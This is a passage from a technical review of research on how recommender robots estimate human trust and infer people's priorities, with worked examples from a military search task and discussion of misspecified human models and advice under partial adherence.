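The robot chooses its advice by expected reward, before anyone knows what is inside the building, but the success test uses what was actually there. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance of a threat and a health weight of 0.8, advice to use the armoured robot is clearly sound. But four times in ten the building will be empty and the advice will count as a failure. Over many such sites, with gains of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, trust would settle at about 0.43, even though the robot has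 the same weights as the person and always recommends what they should prefer. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, a person's trust in the robot fell in this way when both were extremely cautious.

The robot could instead judge its advice by expected reward, using the drone's estimate of the chance of a threat. Good advice that happened to turn out badly would then count as a success. The exact health weight would also matter more, because it sets the threshold against which the chance of a threat is compared for each person.

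It isn't clear which rule is closer to how people judge advice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that people lose more trust after an automation error if the final result is bad than if no harm follows. The Michigan rule doesn't capture this pattern either, because it gives the same penalty for dangerous advice whether the soldier was shot or the participant ignored the advice and stayed safe. The experiment may also encourage people to judge by outcomes, because the screen where they rate their trust shows them again whether the site held a threat. The same screen shows the drone's figure, so participants have the information to judge the advice more fairly.

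*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people's trust after a robot failure depended on the severity of both that failure and the previous one. A label of success or failure doesn't record severity. For a person with a health weight of 0.8, following advice to go in unprotected when a gunman is waiting yields 6 less reward than the alternative, and following advice to use the armoured robot at an empty site yields 2 less. The Beta model adds the same amount to β in both cases. A robot could make the failure gain proportional to the lost reward, but a rough estimate of the health weight would then no longer be enough.

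Comparing each recommendation with its alternative is also easy only because there are two actions. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that success is harder to define with more actions. The person might compare the advice with the best action available, the one they would have chosen themselves, or any that seemed good enough.

### What the robots knew about trust

Participants used a slider to rate their trust in the Michigan robots after every site, so the robots did not have to work out trust from their own record alone. The slider ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 2, and the mission clock stopped while participants used it. In the 2022 study, the robot used each new rating to refit its four numbers for that person. The robot in the later simulation estimates these numbers the same way from the simulated person's trust feedback.

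The published errors therefore measure how well the model fills in trust between ratings, and a robot outside the laboratory would receive far fewer ratings. Guo and Yang tested the effect of less frequent ratings. The model's error was 0.059 with a rating every 2 trials and 0.085 with one every 25. The increase is modest, but trust in their data usually settled after the early trials, which makes long gaps easier to fill. Their comparisons with older models don't show how much the Beta model improves on repeating the person's last rating.

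The error in the 2022 search task was 0.127, considerably higher than in the drone task. The tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that the researchers judged the advice by their own weights, and some participants may have used different weights.

After each mission in the later experiments, participants also completed Muir's questionnaire, a standard trust survey with nine questions answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The answers provide a check on the site-by-site ratings, but they come too late to help the robot during the mission. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that such questionnaires may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust. They can also measure different things. In one of the two questionnaires in that study, people judge how reliably the robot performed, while in the other they report feelings during the interaction, such as whether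 the robot's movements made them uneasy.

Participants also have to know which of the three machines they are rating. In the 12-person study, Bhat and colleagues told participants that a separate "intelligent agent" gave the recommendations and asked them to rate their trust in that agent. Each participant worked with all three designs, because trust changes so differently from person to person that comparisons between separate groups would be hard to interpret. The order of the designs varied.

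### Differences between people

Guo and Yang found three patterns in their data, and Bhat and colleagues found them again in 2022 among 45 people who each searched 100 houses. "Bayesian decision makers" raise and lower their trust much as the model predicts, and their trust is generally high. "Disbelievers" are also predictable, but their trust stays low. "Oscillators" change their trust rapidly. The researchers sorted people by their average trust and by the size of the model's error, so "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust this model predicts poorly.

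Good advice will do little to raise a disbeliever's trust, and a robot's forecasts of an oscillator's trust may be too unreliable to plan with. Recognising these types in advance would help, so Bhat and colleagues looked for personal traits that might predict them. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than both other groups and were less extroverted than oscillators. The paper's abstract also describes disbelievers as less agreeable, but they did not differ significantly from either group on that trait. Oscillators ended the task more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. The result on expectations seems the most useful, because a robot could ask about expectations before starting work and because it was the clearest result in a study that tested several traits on 45 people split into three groups.

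A model fitted to one person can also overfit. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) compared models fitted to individuals, to everyone together, and to clusters of people whose trust responded similarly. The individual models overfitted because people responded differently in the training and test data. The cluster models could predict better than the other two, provided each person was in a suitable cluster. A Michigan robot has at most 40 ratings per mission from which to estimate four numbers, so it might also benefit from using data from similar people.

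### Other ways to estimate trust

The Beta model can also work with continuous rewards. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a robot arm that carries a tile around an obstacle. A person first guides the arm by hand, and the robot learns a reward function that gives higher scores to behaviour that resembles these demonstrations. At each of the task's 20 timesteps, a reward above a learned threshold increases α and a lower one increases β. The size of the reward affects how much they increase, and older experience gradually counts for less. This avoids two weaknesses of the original model, but the trust estimate now depends on the details of the learned reward function.

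Dagdanov and colleagues compared their method with Guo and Yang's simpler model in five test runs. The simpler model was closer to the person's reported trust in the first two, with errors of 5.6 and 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.3 and 0.9 for the new method. The new method was closer in the last three, with errors of 8.9, 3.5 and 0.2 points, compared with between 18 and 19 for the simpler model. All five runs involved the same man, who had worked with robots before and reported distrust every time. He rated his trust only at the end of each run, so the changes that the method estimated within a run could not be checked. Both models needed his ratings to set their parameters.

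An estimator does not need a reward function if it treats acceptance of advice as evidence of trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) uses a questionnaire to set a person's initial trust, then builds a Beta distribution from how often they accept or reject the system's advice. Such an estimator could easily be wrong in the search task, where agreement is weak evidence of trust.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) inferred trust from a person's choices and the robot's results. Participants sorted medicine in a simulated hospital and decided, for each delivery, whether to send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. The study used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unseen state, here high or low trust, changes from one trial to the next and influences what the person does. The model takes in the person's choice, the outcome, the difficulty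 of the delivery and any message in which the robot explains, apologises for or denies a failure. On simple deliveries, people in the high-trust state always sent the robot on its own, and people in the low-trust state did so 51% of the time.

The model's estimates rose with participants' reported trust, but the comparison used ratings averaged over three trials and the median estimate at each level. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the model to the pooled choices of 16 people and did not report a prediction error that can be compared with Guo and Yang's.

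This model doesn't learn a reward function either, because a delivery either succeeds or fails, and without one the participants' choices are hard to interpret. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. Participants earned 50 points for a successful autonomous delivery and lost 100 for a failed one, an average gain of 12.5 points per delivery. They earned 30 for steering the robot themselves. Someone who judged the robot's reliability perfectly and wanted the highest score should therefore have steered it every time, and the model would have estimated their trust as low. An estimator needs some account of what the person is trying to achieve to distinguish distrust from a sensible preference.

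Other researchers look for signs of trust in people's behaviour. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured what they believed was a hazardous chemical into it. After each round, participants chose which of two robot movements gave them more trust. A classifier predicted this choice with 84% accuracy from reaction time, attention, body movement and features of the robot's motion. This method needs no reward function, but it predicts only which movement a person trusts more, not how much they trust the robot.

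The 84% is probably too high. The researchers had 210 real comparisons and added 630 synthetic ones, which they labelled by their similarity to the real data. They seem to have done this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test cases would have taken their labels from training cases. The signs also varied between people. One participant focused more on the task when they preferred the new movement, and another focused less, so a robot would have to learn each partner's signs.

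Brain activity and pupil size are further from practical use. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, had 30 people use three music recommenders that predicted their tastes correctly 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. They modelled how listeners learned to expect reward from each recommender's cues, but did not need the listeners' reward weights or build a working trust estimator. Activity in one band of brain waves was lower with the 80% recommender than with the other two. It did not differ significantly between the 50% and 20% recommenders, although listeners' ratings showed more trust in the 50% one.

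## What goes wrong when the robot's model of the human is wrong?

The Michigan robot needs an estimate of trust to learn the health weight from accepted advice, and it needs an estimate of the health weight to update its trust estimate. An error in either estimate can therefore spread to the other.

### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose a person has a health weight of 0.3, but the robot thinks 0.7 is three times as likely, which gives it a mean estimate of 0.6. At a site with a 50% chance of a threat, it advises going in unprotected, and a gunman is waiting. By the person's weights, the advice lost 3 units of reward where protection would have lost 7, so it succeeded. By the robot's estimate, it lost 6 where protection would have lost 4, so the robot records a failure. With α at 100, β at 50 and the gains of 10 and 20 used earlier, the person's trust rises from 0.67 to 0.69 while the robot's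 estimate of it falls to 0.59. (To isolate the effect of the label, ignore what the robot learns from the person's choice at this site.)

At the next site, the chance of a threat is 70% and the robot recommends using the armoured robot. The person would rather not use it but agrees out of trust. A robot with the correct trust value, 0.69, would count this acceptance as evidence favouring a weight of 0.7 by 1.39 to 1. This robot assigns a lower probability to trust as the explanation, so it uses a ratio of 1.60 to 1, and its mean estimate of the weight rises to 0.63 instead of 0.62.

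One wrong label does little harm, but after five the robot would estimate trust at 0.40 when it was really 0.75. It would then treat the same acceptance as evidence at odds of 2.28 to 1 instead of 1.29 to 1. Each such acceptance pushes the estimated weight further above 0.5, so the robot keeps mislabelling its advice.

If the robot overestimates trust, it attributes too many acceptances to trust and learns too little from them, which slows the drift. A refusal can stop the drift altogether, because a wrong trust estimate cannot distort the evidence from a refusal. The loop is therefore most dangerous with people who accept nearly everything. If the person in the example had refused the armoured robot, the mean estimate would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.41, and the robot would have labelled its next piece of advice correctly.

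Reported trust helps because the robot does not have to infer it from the person's choices. A rating of 0.69 after the first site would conflict with the robot's estimate of 0.59 before the robot had to interpret another choice. But the t in the acceptance formula is the probability that the person follows advice without weighing it up, and someone who rates their trust at 70 may not do that 70% of the time. The ratings also do not correct the wrong labels.

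The Michigan simulation cannot show how much errors in the robot's model of the human matter, because Bhat and colleagues simulated people who choose by the same formula and update their trust by the same rule that the robot assumes. The simulation tests whether the robot can learn about someone who fits its model, and real participants may not.

### Why did the person refuse?

In the Michigan model, low trust explains only why a person doesn't follow the advice. They could choose the other action because of their values, a different belief about the danger, or a slip.

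Beliefs are the hardest to separate from values. With both penalties at 10, the armoured robot's expected advantage over going in unprotected is

10 × (w(1 + p) − 1)

where w is the person's health weight and p is the chance of a threat as they see it. The choice depends only on the product w(1 + p), so a higher weight and a higher perceived danger have the same effect. Compare a person with a weight of 0.75 who believes the drone with a worried person whose weight is 0.6 but who thinks the drone understates the danger.

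| Drone's figure | Chance the worried person believes | Armoured robot's advantage, for either person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | −1.0 |
| 40% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 60% | 100% | +2.0 |

At these sites the two people make each choice with the same probability, so the robot will conclude that both have a weight of 0.75. The mistake does no harm if the robot only has to predict their choices, and the robot will still label its advice correctly, since both weights are above 0.5. The mistake does harm if the robot adopts the weight as its own, because it then treats the worried person's misjudgement of the danger as a preference. At a site with a 50% chance of a threat, an adaptive learner would tell that person to use the armoured robot, although by their own weight and the drone's figure they would do better without it.

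Slips are easier to recognise, because they make someone choose differently at similar sites. The robot could also tell trust apart from values if it sometimes gave opposite advice at similar sites. A trusting person would follow both recommendations, while an independent one would keep choosing the same action. A robot that always gives its best advice rarely gives opposite advice at similar sites, so it rarely gets to make this comparison.

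Some people may also refuse advice because it comes from a robot. In the Michigan model, distrust can make a person ignore the robot but never deliberately oppose it, so the robot would misread a contrarian's refusals as evidence of how much they value health and time. *Bias-aware Human Decision Modeling for Human-Robot Teams* (Challa, 2025) used a survey before a team mission to score each participant's leaning towards or against AI help. A recommender could use a similar score to set its initial estimate of trust, so that it doesn't mistake a general dislike of automated advice for evidence of the person's priorities.

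### What observation cannot settle

More data would not solve the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed actions.

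Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, might want to do exactly what they do at each moment and do it perfectly, or might want to do the opposite and fail every time. Given a description of the behaviour, each of these explanations takes only a few more lines of code.

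A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how strong each of the person's biases is, and even why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Their results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

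In the search task, every probability in the Michigan choice formula stays the same if κ and both reward weights change sign. Someone who sends in the armoured robot may therefore value the soldier's health and choose well, or want the soldier hurt and choose badly. The Michigan model excludes the second possibility by requiring κ to be positive and the weights to lie between 0 and 1. These requirements are sensible, but the designers chose them, and no choice a participant makes could test them.

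Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The practical question is how few of them a robot needs. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality* that this improved very little on treating people as noisily rational, as the softmax rule does. Shah and colleagues blamed their neural network, which was less reliable than exact planning. Other researchers have built specific biases from psychology into their models of people, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

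Asking people what they want gives the robot another kind of data, but it still needs an assumption about how their answers relate to their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say they value.

The theorem is therefore a weak objection to the Michigan robot, which always relies on assumptions to learn. A more useful question for its designers is how wrong the reward estimate becomes when those assumptions are only roughly right.

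### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the robot's model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as moving a joystick. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the robot's model, but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the observed actions, a coincidence they argue is unlikely in practice.

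The good news is a bound on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the real and assumed choice probabilities

The gap between the robot's model and the person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. As the model improves, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to this gap.

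The bound holds only if the data identify a single reward function and the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, once increasing a parameter makes an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again.

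The Michigan acceptance formula fails this condition. Suppose trust is 0.5, the chance of a threat is 70% and the robot recommends the armoured robot. The probability of acceptance is 50% for a health weight of 0.3, 59% for 0.5 and 93% for 0.7. The logarithm of this probability rises faster between weights of 0.5 and 0.7 than between 0.3 and 0.5, so its curve bends upwards. It does so because trust keeps the probability of acceptance from falling below 50%, however little the person cares about health. The probability of refusal does meet the condition, but the guarantee does not cover a robot that also learns from acceptances. This doesn't prove that the robot's errors will be large.

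Hong and colleagues also simulated people who misjudged how the world works, thought too little about the future or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the robot's model of the person produced small errors in the reward it inferred. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. As they moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

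The result is encouraging, but each change to the model moved it directly toward the correct one. Researchers who correct one bias at a time can't count on their changes doing the same. The task also had only one unknown number, so it was unlikely that different reward functions could explain the same flight.

### When small errors become large

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the standard models of human choice can give badly wrong reward functions after even a tiny error in the discount factor, which sets how much the person values later rewards, or in the assumed consequences of each action. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions give the same ranking of all ways of behaving and 1 is the maximum difference, the models cannot guarantee any error bound below 0.5.

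The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this can mislead, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's preferences, while two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign look close but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that real data rarely identify a single reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

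The papers also consider different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any function, including one that gives a huge bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. With the correct discount factor, the bonus and the later deduction cancel, and behaviour does not change. If the factor is slightly wrong, they do not fully cancel, and because the bonus can be arbitrarily large, the difference can outweigh the rest of the reward. The Michigan robot cannot make this mistake, because its reward function contains only health and time. Limiting the robot to a few meaningful goals rules out strange explanations of the person's behaviour, but it also leaves the robot unable to account for a person who cares about something else.

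The warning about the future still applies, in a milder form, to the Michigan model, in which people ignore later sites. A participant who worries that their 25 minutes will run out may skip the armoured robot early to save time for more dangerous buildings. The robot would wrongly conclude that they care little about health.

Skalse and Abate do find one harmless error. A robot that assumes the wrong κ infers rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves the person's priorities intact. The error is not harmless for the Michigan robot, which requires the two weights to add up to 1 and so cannot shrink both while keeping their ratio right. Suppose someone with a health weight of 0.8 decides alone and rather erratically, with a κ of 0.2. At sites with a 70% chance of a threat, they pick the armoured robot 67% of the time. A robot that assumes a κ of 1 would infer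 a health weight of about 0.63. If it adopted that weight, it would recommend protection only when the chance of a threat was above 59%, whereas the person's own weight puts the threshold at 25%.

Skalse and Abate also show that slight errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. Their proof relies on people whose rewards are all close to zero, and the requirement that weights add up to 1 rules such people out. The Michigan designers could keep this benefit and reduce the other problem by estimating κ for each person.

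### Getting the kind of bias right

We cannot model human choice perfectly, so it matters whether rough models help. Chan and colleagues studied this with simulated people, since nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. They produced each bias by changing one part of the equation a perfect planner would solve. Some simulated people were too optimistic, some exaggerated their control over events, and others looked only a few steps ahead.

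A robot that treated people as noisily rational when they were not sometimes estimated their rewards less accurately than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, one short-sighted person headed for a small nearby reward because they never considered a larger one further away. The robot inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the larger one.

Often the robot's model of the person needed to get only the kind of bias right. If the model correctly treated the person as short-sighted but got the degree wrong, the robot usually still did much better than if it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when its model mixed up two forms of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting and a fixed limit on how far ahead the person plans.

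Chan and colleagues found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, if the robot models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever one they had, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged into traffic if they did not, so the robot learned more about their goals.

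Noise in a person's choices can be informative for a similar reason. In the search task, a perfectly rational person's choice shows only which side of a threshold their weight falls on. Someone who sometimes slips does so more often when the two options are nearly equal, so how often they slip shows how strongly they prefer one option. But measuring that frequency takes many similar choices, and one mission offers few.

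For the Michigan robot, these results suggest checking first for large, systematic errors in its model of the person. For example, the model may wrongly assume that the person believes the drone or never plans ahead. Fine-tuning κ matters less if one of these assumptions is badly wrong.

### Noticing that no known goal fits

A robot can also check whether its model explains the person at all. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot whose features don't include distance from the table will still pick the known goal that best fits the push, even if the fit is poor, and may become confident in it.

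Their robot learns the rationality coefficient along with the goal, instead of fixing it in advance. They write the coefficient as β, but it does the same job as κ:

new P(goal, κ) ∝ P(observed action | goal, κ) × old P(goal, κ)

If a goal explains the person's actions well, the robot's estimate of κ rises. If the actions look poor under every known goal, only a low κ can explain them. A robot that lowered κ in this way would learn less from each action, so it would hardly change its estimate of what the person wants.

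Bobu and colleagues applied the method to full demonstrations and to physical corrections, using a robot arm and only a few possible features. They acknowledge that when a person pursues a goal the robot doesn't know, the robot may think the person is pursuing a known goal with slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of goals grows, because one of them will usually fit a single action reasonably well. The robot needs varied evidence to detect that none of its goals fits all of the person's behaviour.

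In the search task, confidence could be low because the person cares about something besides health and time, does not believe the drone, or is choosing carelessly. The robot could not tell which from low confidence alone, but it would still be a useful signal to stop adapting and ask.

### Learning rules that tolerate clumsy teachers

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, keep the goals fixed and redesign the learning rule. They start from the kind of rule that Losey and colleagues used, in which each push shifts a single best estimate of the weights. They then work out which shifts bring the estimate closer to the truth. For a single weight, the condition is

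step² < 2 × step × error

where the error is the true weight minus the current estimate. If the true weight is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.5, any upward step smaller than 0.4 helps. A larger step overshoots so far that the estimate ends up worse than before, and a downward step always makes it worse. A person who pushes too hard can therefore keep the robot swinging from one side of the right answer to the other.

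During a real task, the robot cannot check this condition because it doesn't know the true weights, so Mehta and colleagues train it beforehand on simulated people whose weights are known. They draw the weights from a prior, generate the pushes an ideal teacher would make, and add random errors. A neural network learns a correction to the original rule so that as many of these pushes as possible move the estimate the right way. They limit the size of the correction so that it cannot outweigh the original rule.

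In simulations of highway driving and a robot arm, the new rule beat the alternatives when people behaved much as they had in training. The alternatives included Losey and colleagues' rule of updating one weight at a time and a version of Bobu and colleagues' method that ignores pushes no known goal can explain. In the driving task, the new rule lost its advantage over most of the alternatives when the drivers' actions became much noisier and more biased. In both tasks, it did about as well as the existing methods when the prior was wrong.

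Mehta and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With the new rule, participants spent less time correcting the arm, and its final path was closer to the ideal one. They also found the arm more intuitive to teach. With the two older methods, some people kept pushing for a long time without much improvement, and others gave up after a few corrections. The comparison favours the new rule, though, because its prior already included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks. The published averages combine all three, so they don't show how much the rule helped on the third task alone. The researchers also showed participants the ideal path first, so nobody was teaching their own preference.

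The two remedies treat an unusual person differently. Bobu and colleagues' robot learns little from someone it cannot explain, which is safe but may mean that the person keeps pushing without getting what they want. Mehta and colleagues' robot interprets an ambiguous push as a request for one of the goals it expects, which helps a clumsy person with ordinary preferences but hinders a precise person with rare ones. If the robot favours expected goals too strongly, nobody can teach it a goal outside its prior. Mehta and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by having the robot estimate how skilled its teacher is and favour expected goals less when the teaching is good.

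## How does the robot balance learning about the person against getting the task done?

A robot with only a rough idea of someone's goals still has to give advice at the next site. The advice affects the result at that site, the person's trust at later ones, and how much the robot can learn from the reply. The Michigan planner accounts for reward and trust, but not for what the robot could learn.

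### Looking ahead with trust

To plan backwards from the last site, Bhat and colleagues use a method called value iteration. At site i, the robot gives each possible recommendation a a score:

Q_i(s, a) = E[R_i(a)] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{i+1}(s′)

E[R_i(a)] is the expected reward at this site from recommendation a, allowing for the chance that the person rejects it. The state s describes the person's trust, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the recommendation moves it to s′. V_{i+1}(s′) is the best score available from the next site onwards, starting from s′, and γ is the discount factor. At the last site there are no later rewards to consider, so the robot picks the recommendation with the highest expected reward.

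In their 2022 version, Bhat and colleagues used both Beta parameters as the state for this calculation, rather than just the average level of trust, because a firmly held opinion changes less than a tentative one. If the robot knows the person's starting values and gains, these parameters depend only on how many successes and failures have occurred. A 40-site mission then has only 820 possible states, so the calculation is quick.

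Under the bounded-rationality-disuse model, the person's trust, t, measures the robot's influence. Recommending action a instead of the alternative raises the chance that the person takes a from (1 − t) q(a) to t + (1 − t) q(a), an increase of exactly t. Recommending the better action therefore raises the expected reward by t times the difference in reward between the two actions.

Suppose the earlier non-adaptive learner, with a health weight of 0.4, advises a person whose weight is 0.8, and every site has a 60% chance of a threat. By the robot's weights, the expected reward for going in unprotected is 3.6 higher than for using the armoured robot. If trust is 0.67, recommending going in unprotected raises the robot's expected reward at this site by 2.4 compared with recommending the armoured robot.

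Judged by the person's weights, the risky advice succeeds 40% of the time and the cautious advice 60%. With α at 100, β at 50 and gains of 10 and 20, expected trust at the next site is 0.63 after risky advice and 0.65 after cautious advice. The lower trust reduces the robot's expected reward by about 0.07 at the next site and by roughly 1 in total over 39 similar sites. That loss is too small to change the robot's advice, so it recommends going in, as it would if it ignored trust.

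Planning for trust changes the robot's advice when little is at stake now and more is at stake later. If the robot preferred going in by only 0.5 at the present site, it would gain 0.33 by recommending that but lose about 1 afterwards, so it would recommend the armoured robot instead.

The 2022 version also added a bonus to the reward whenever the advice succeeded. The bonus was proportional to the square root of the number of sites left, so in a 100-house mission it fell to half its initial size with 25 houses left and to zero at the end. But value iteration already accounts for the future value of trust. Adding a bonus makes trust a goal in itself, and the robot may give up other reward to gain trust it will never use. The reward function in the 2024 studies has no such bonus.

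### When the best decision is poor advice

If trust never changed, the robot would have no reason to plan ahead in the search task. In the model, the sites affect each other only through trust, so the best advice would be the best action at each site. In many other tasks, one decision determines which decisions come next, and a person who follows only part of a plan can end up worse off than one who ignores it.

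Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this problem. People often override algorithmic advice, yet most planners assume that they will carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the person a policy of their own, meaning a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, and mix it with the recommended one:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

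Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the policy the person would follow unaided, and π_eff is the policy that results. The adherence level θ is the probability that the person follows the advice. This is the bounded-rationality-disuse model with trust fixed at θ and the person's noisy judgement as π_base.

One of their examples could describe a doctor who is offered a new treatment. With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual treatment is worth 0.5. The new one is worth 0.55 if the doctor also follows the advice about the next step, but −0.45 if the doctor falls back on an old habit then. Suppose the doctor follows each piece of advice 80% of the time.

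- Once started, the new treatment is worth 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × (−0.45) = 0.35 on average.
- The doctor starts it only 80% of the time, so recommending it yields 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38.

The doctor would do better without an algorithm. The new treatment is still the best decision, but recommending it helps only if adherence is above 95%.

Partial adherence can also help. If the doctor's habit at the second step were better than the algorithm's advice, a mixture of the two could do better than either the algorithm or the doctor alone. This can happen only when neither already has the best possible policy.

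To find the best advice, the planner models the outcome of each recommendation as a weighted average of what happens if the person follows it and what happens if they don't. It can then use ordinary value iteration. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the planner adjusts its advice this way, higher adherence never makes the result worse. They also show that a planner that knows only a range for θ gets the best guaranteed result by assuming the lowest value.

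The person's habits matter as much as how often they follow advice. In a simulated maintenance problem, a planner that wrongly assumed the operator would always follow its advice lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. The loss was at most 4.01% when the operator would at least repair a machine that had broken down.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat adherence as given. They suspect that making it depend on past advice would be intractable in complex problems, and they warn that any rule for updating it could be wrong. The Michigan planner can let trust vary because its problem is so small, but its rule for updating trust could still be wrong.

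### How far ahead to look

Building trust means giving up something now for a later benefit, so a planner with a short horizon may never do it. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that tells construction workers when to take a break. The system chooses how far a worker's health must fall before it recommends a break, and how often it then recommends one. The worker follows a recommendation with probability equal to their trust. The designer's objective combines lost health with the work time lost to breaks.

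Suppose a worker's health is 0.2 below a healthy level of 1, and trust is 0.5. In the simulation, taking a break reduces the health shortfall to 0.14 but lowers productivity by 0.2, while carrying on increases the shortfall to 0.24. Health and productivity count equally. The expected loss at this step is 0.145 if the system recommends a break and 0.12 if it says nothing, so a system that minimised only this step's loss would not recommend a break.

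Over 30 steps, Mollabagher and colleagues compared a planner that looks two steps ahead with policies trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. For a worker whose trust changed slowly, the two-step planner made no recommendations until trust and health had both fallen, while the trained policy recommended breaks from the start and gradually built trust. For a worker whose trust changed twice as fast, the trained policy initially produced lower trust and health than the two-step planner but later overtook it. Across all worker types, the trained policies often received more reward, although the two-step planner was competitive and sometimes did better.

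The rule for updating trust makes these results hard to apply to real workers. After a recommendation, trust rises if the worker's health loss is above a personal threshold and falls if it is below. A worker who takes the break and recovers may therefore trust the system less, as if recovering meant the break was unnecessary. The Michigan rule avoids this by comparing the advice with what would have happened under the alternative.

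The simulated system also observes health and trust directly, and no workers took part. Mollabagher and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 121 types of worker, so no policy had to infer the worker's type.

### Learning without trying to learn

The Michigan robot has to learn about the person, but it doesn't plan its recommendations to help it learn. It plans the rest of the mission as if the mean of its belief about the person's health weight were the true value, and it replans after each choice. The state used in value iteration doesn't include the belief, so the robot assigns no value to the information that the person's reply to a recommendation might provide.

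The earlier example shows what this leaves out. The site has a 70% chance of a threat, and the person's health weight is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. An adaptive learner plans with the mean, 0.5, and recommends going in unprotected. If the learner could also say nothing, the person would choose for themselves.

| | Advise going in, trust 0.5 | Advise going in, trust 0.9 | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
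| Chance of correctly guessing the weight afterwards | 72% | 54% | 93% |
| Average expected loss, by the person's own weights | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The robot learns more by saying nothing, because every choice the person makes then reflects their own priorities. Recommending the armoured robot gives the same chance of a correct guess as advising the person to go in, so switching to that advice wouldn't help. Silence is also better for the person when the robot doesn't know their priorities, because they can act on what matters to them.

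The planner would miss this even if it could stay silent, because it would calculate the effect of its advice on someone with a weight of 0.5, and nobody in the example has that weight. Such a person would go in unprotected 82% of the time anyway, and at a trust of 0.5, the advice would slightly reduce their expected loss, from 3.8 to 3.6.

The real recommender has information about the danger that participants don't see, so withholding advice would do more harm in the experiment than it does here. Still, occasionally withholding it at a site would be a simple way to learn about someone who accepts nearly every recommendation. The Michigan robot can't do this because it has to recommend something at every site.

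### Acting to gain information

Control theorists call the general problem dual control because each action both advances the task and affects what information the controller will have later. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe most planning around people as "passively adaptive", meaning that the robot updates its beliefs but doesn't consider those updates when choosing actions. The Michigan planner fits this description.

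An ideal planner would include its belief b in the state, alongside the physical situation x:

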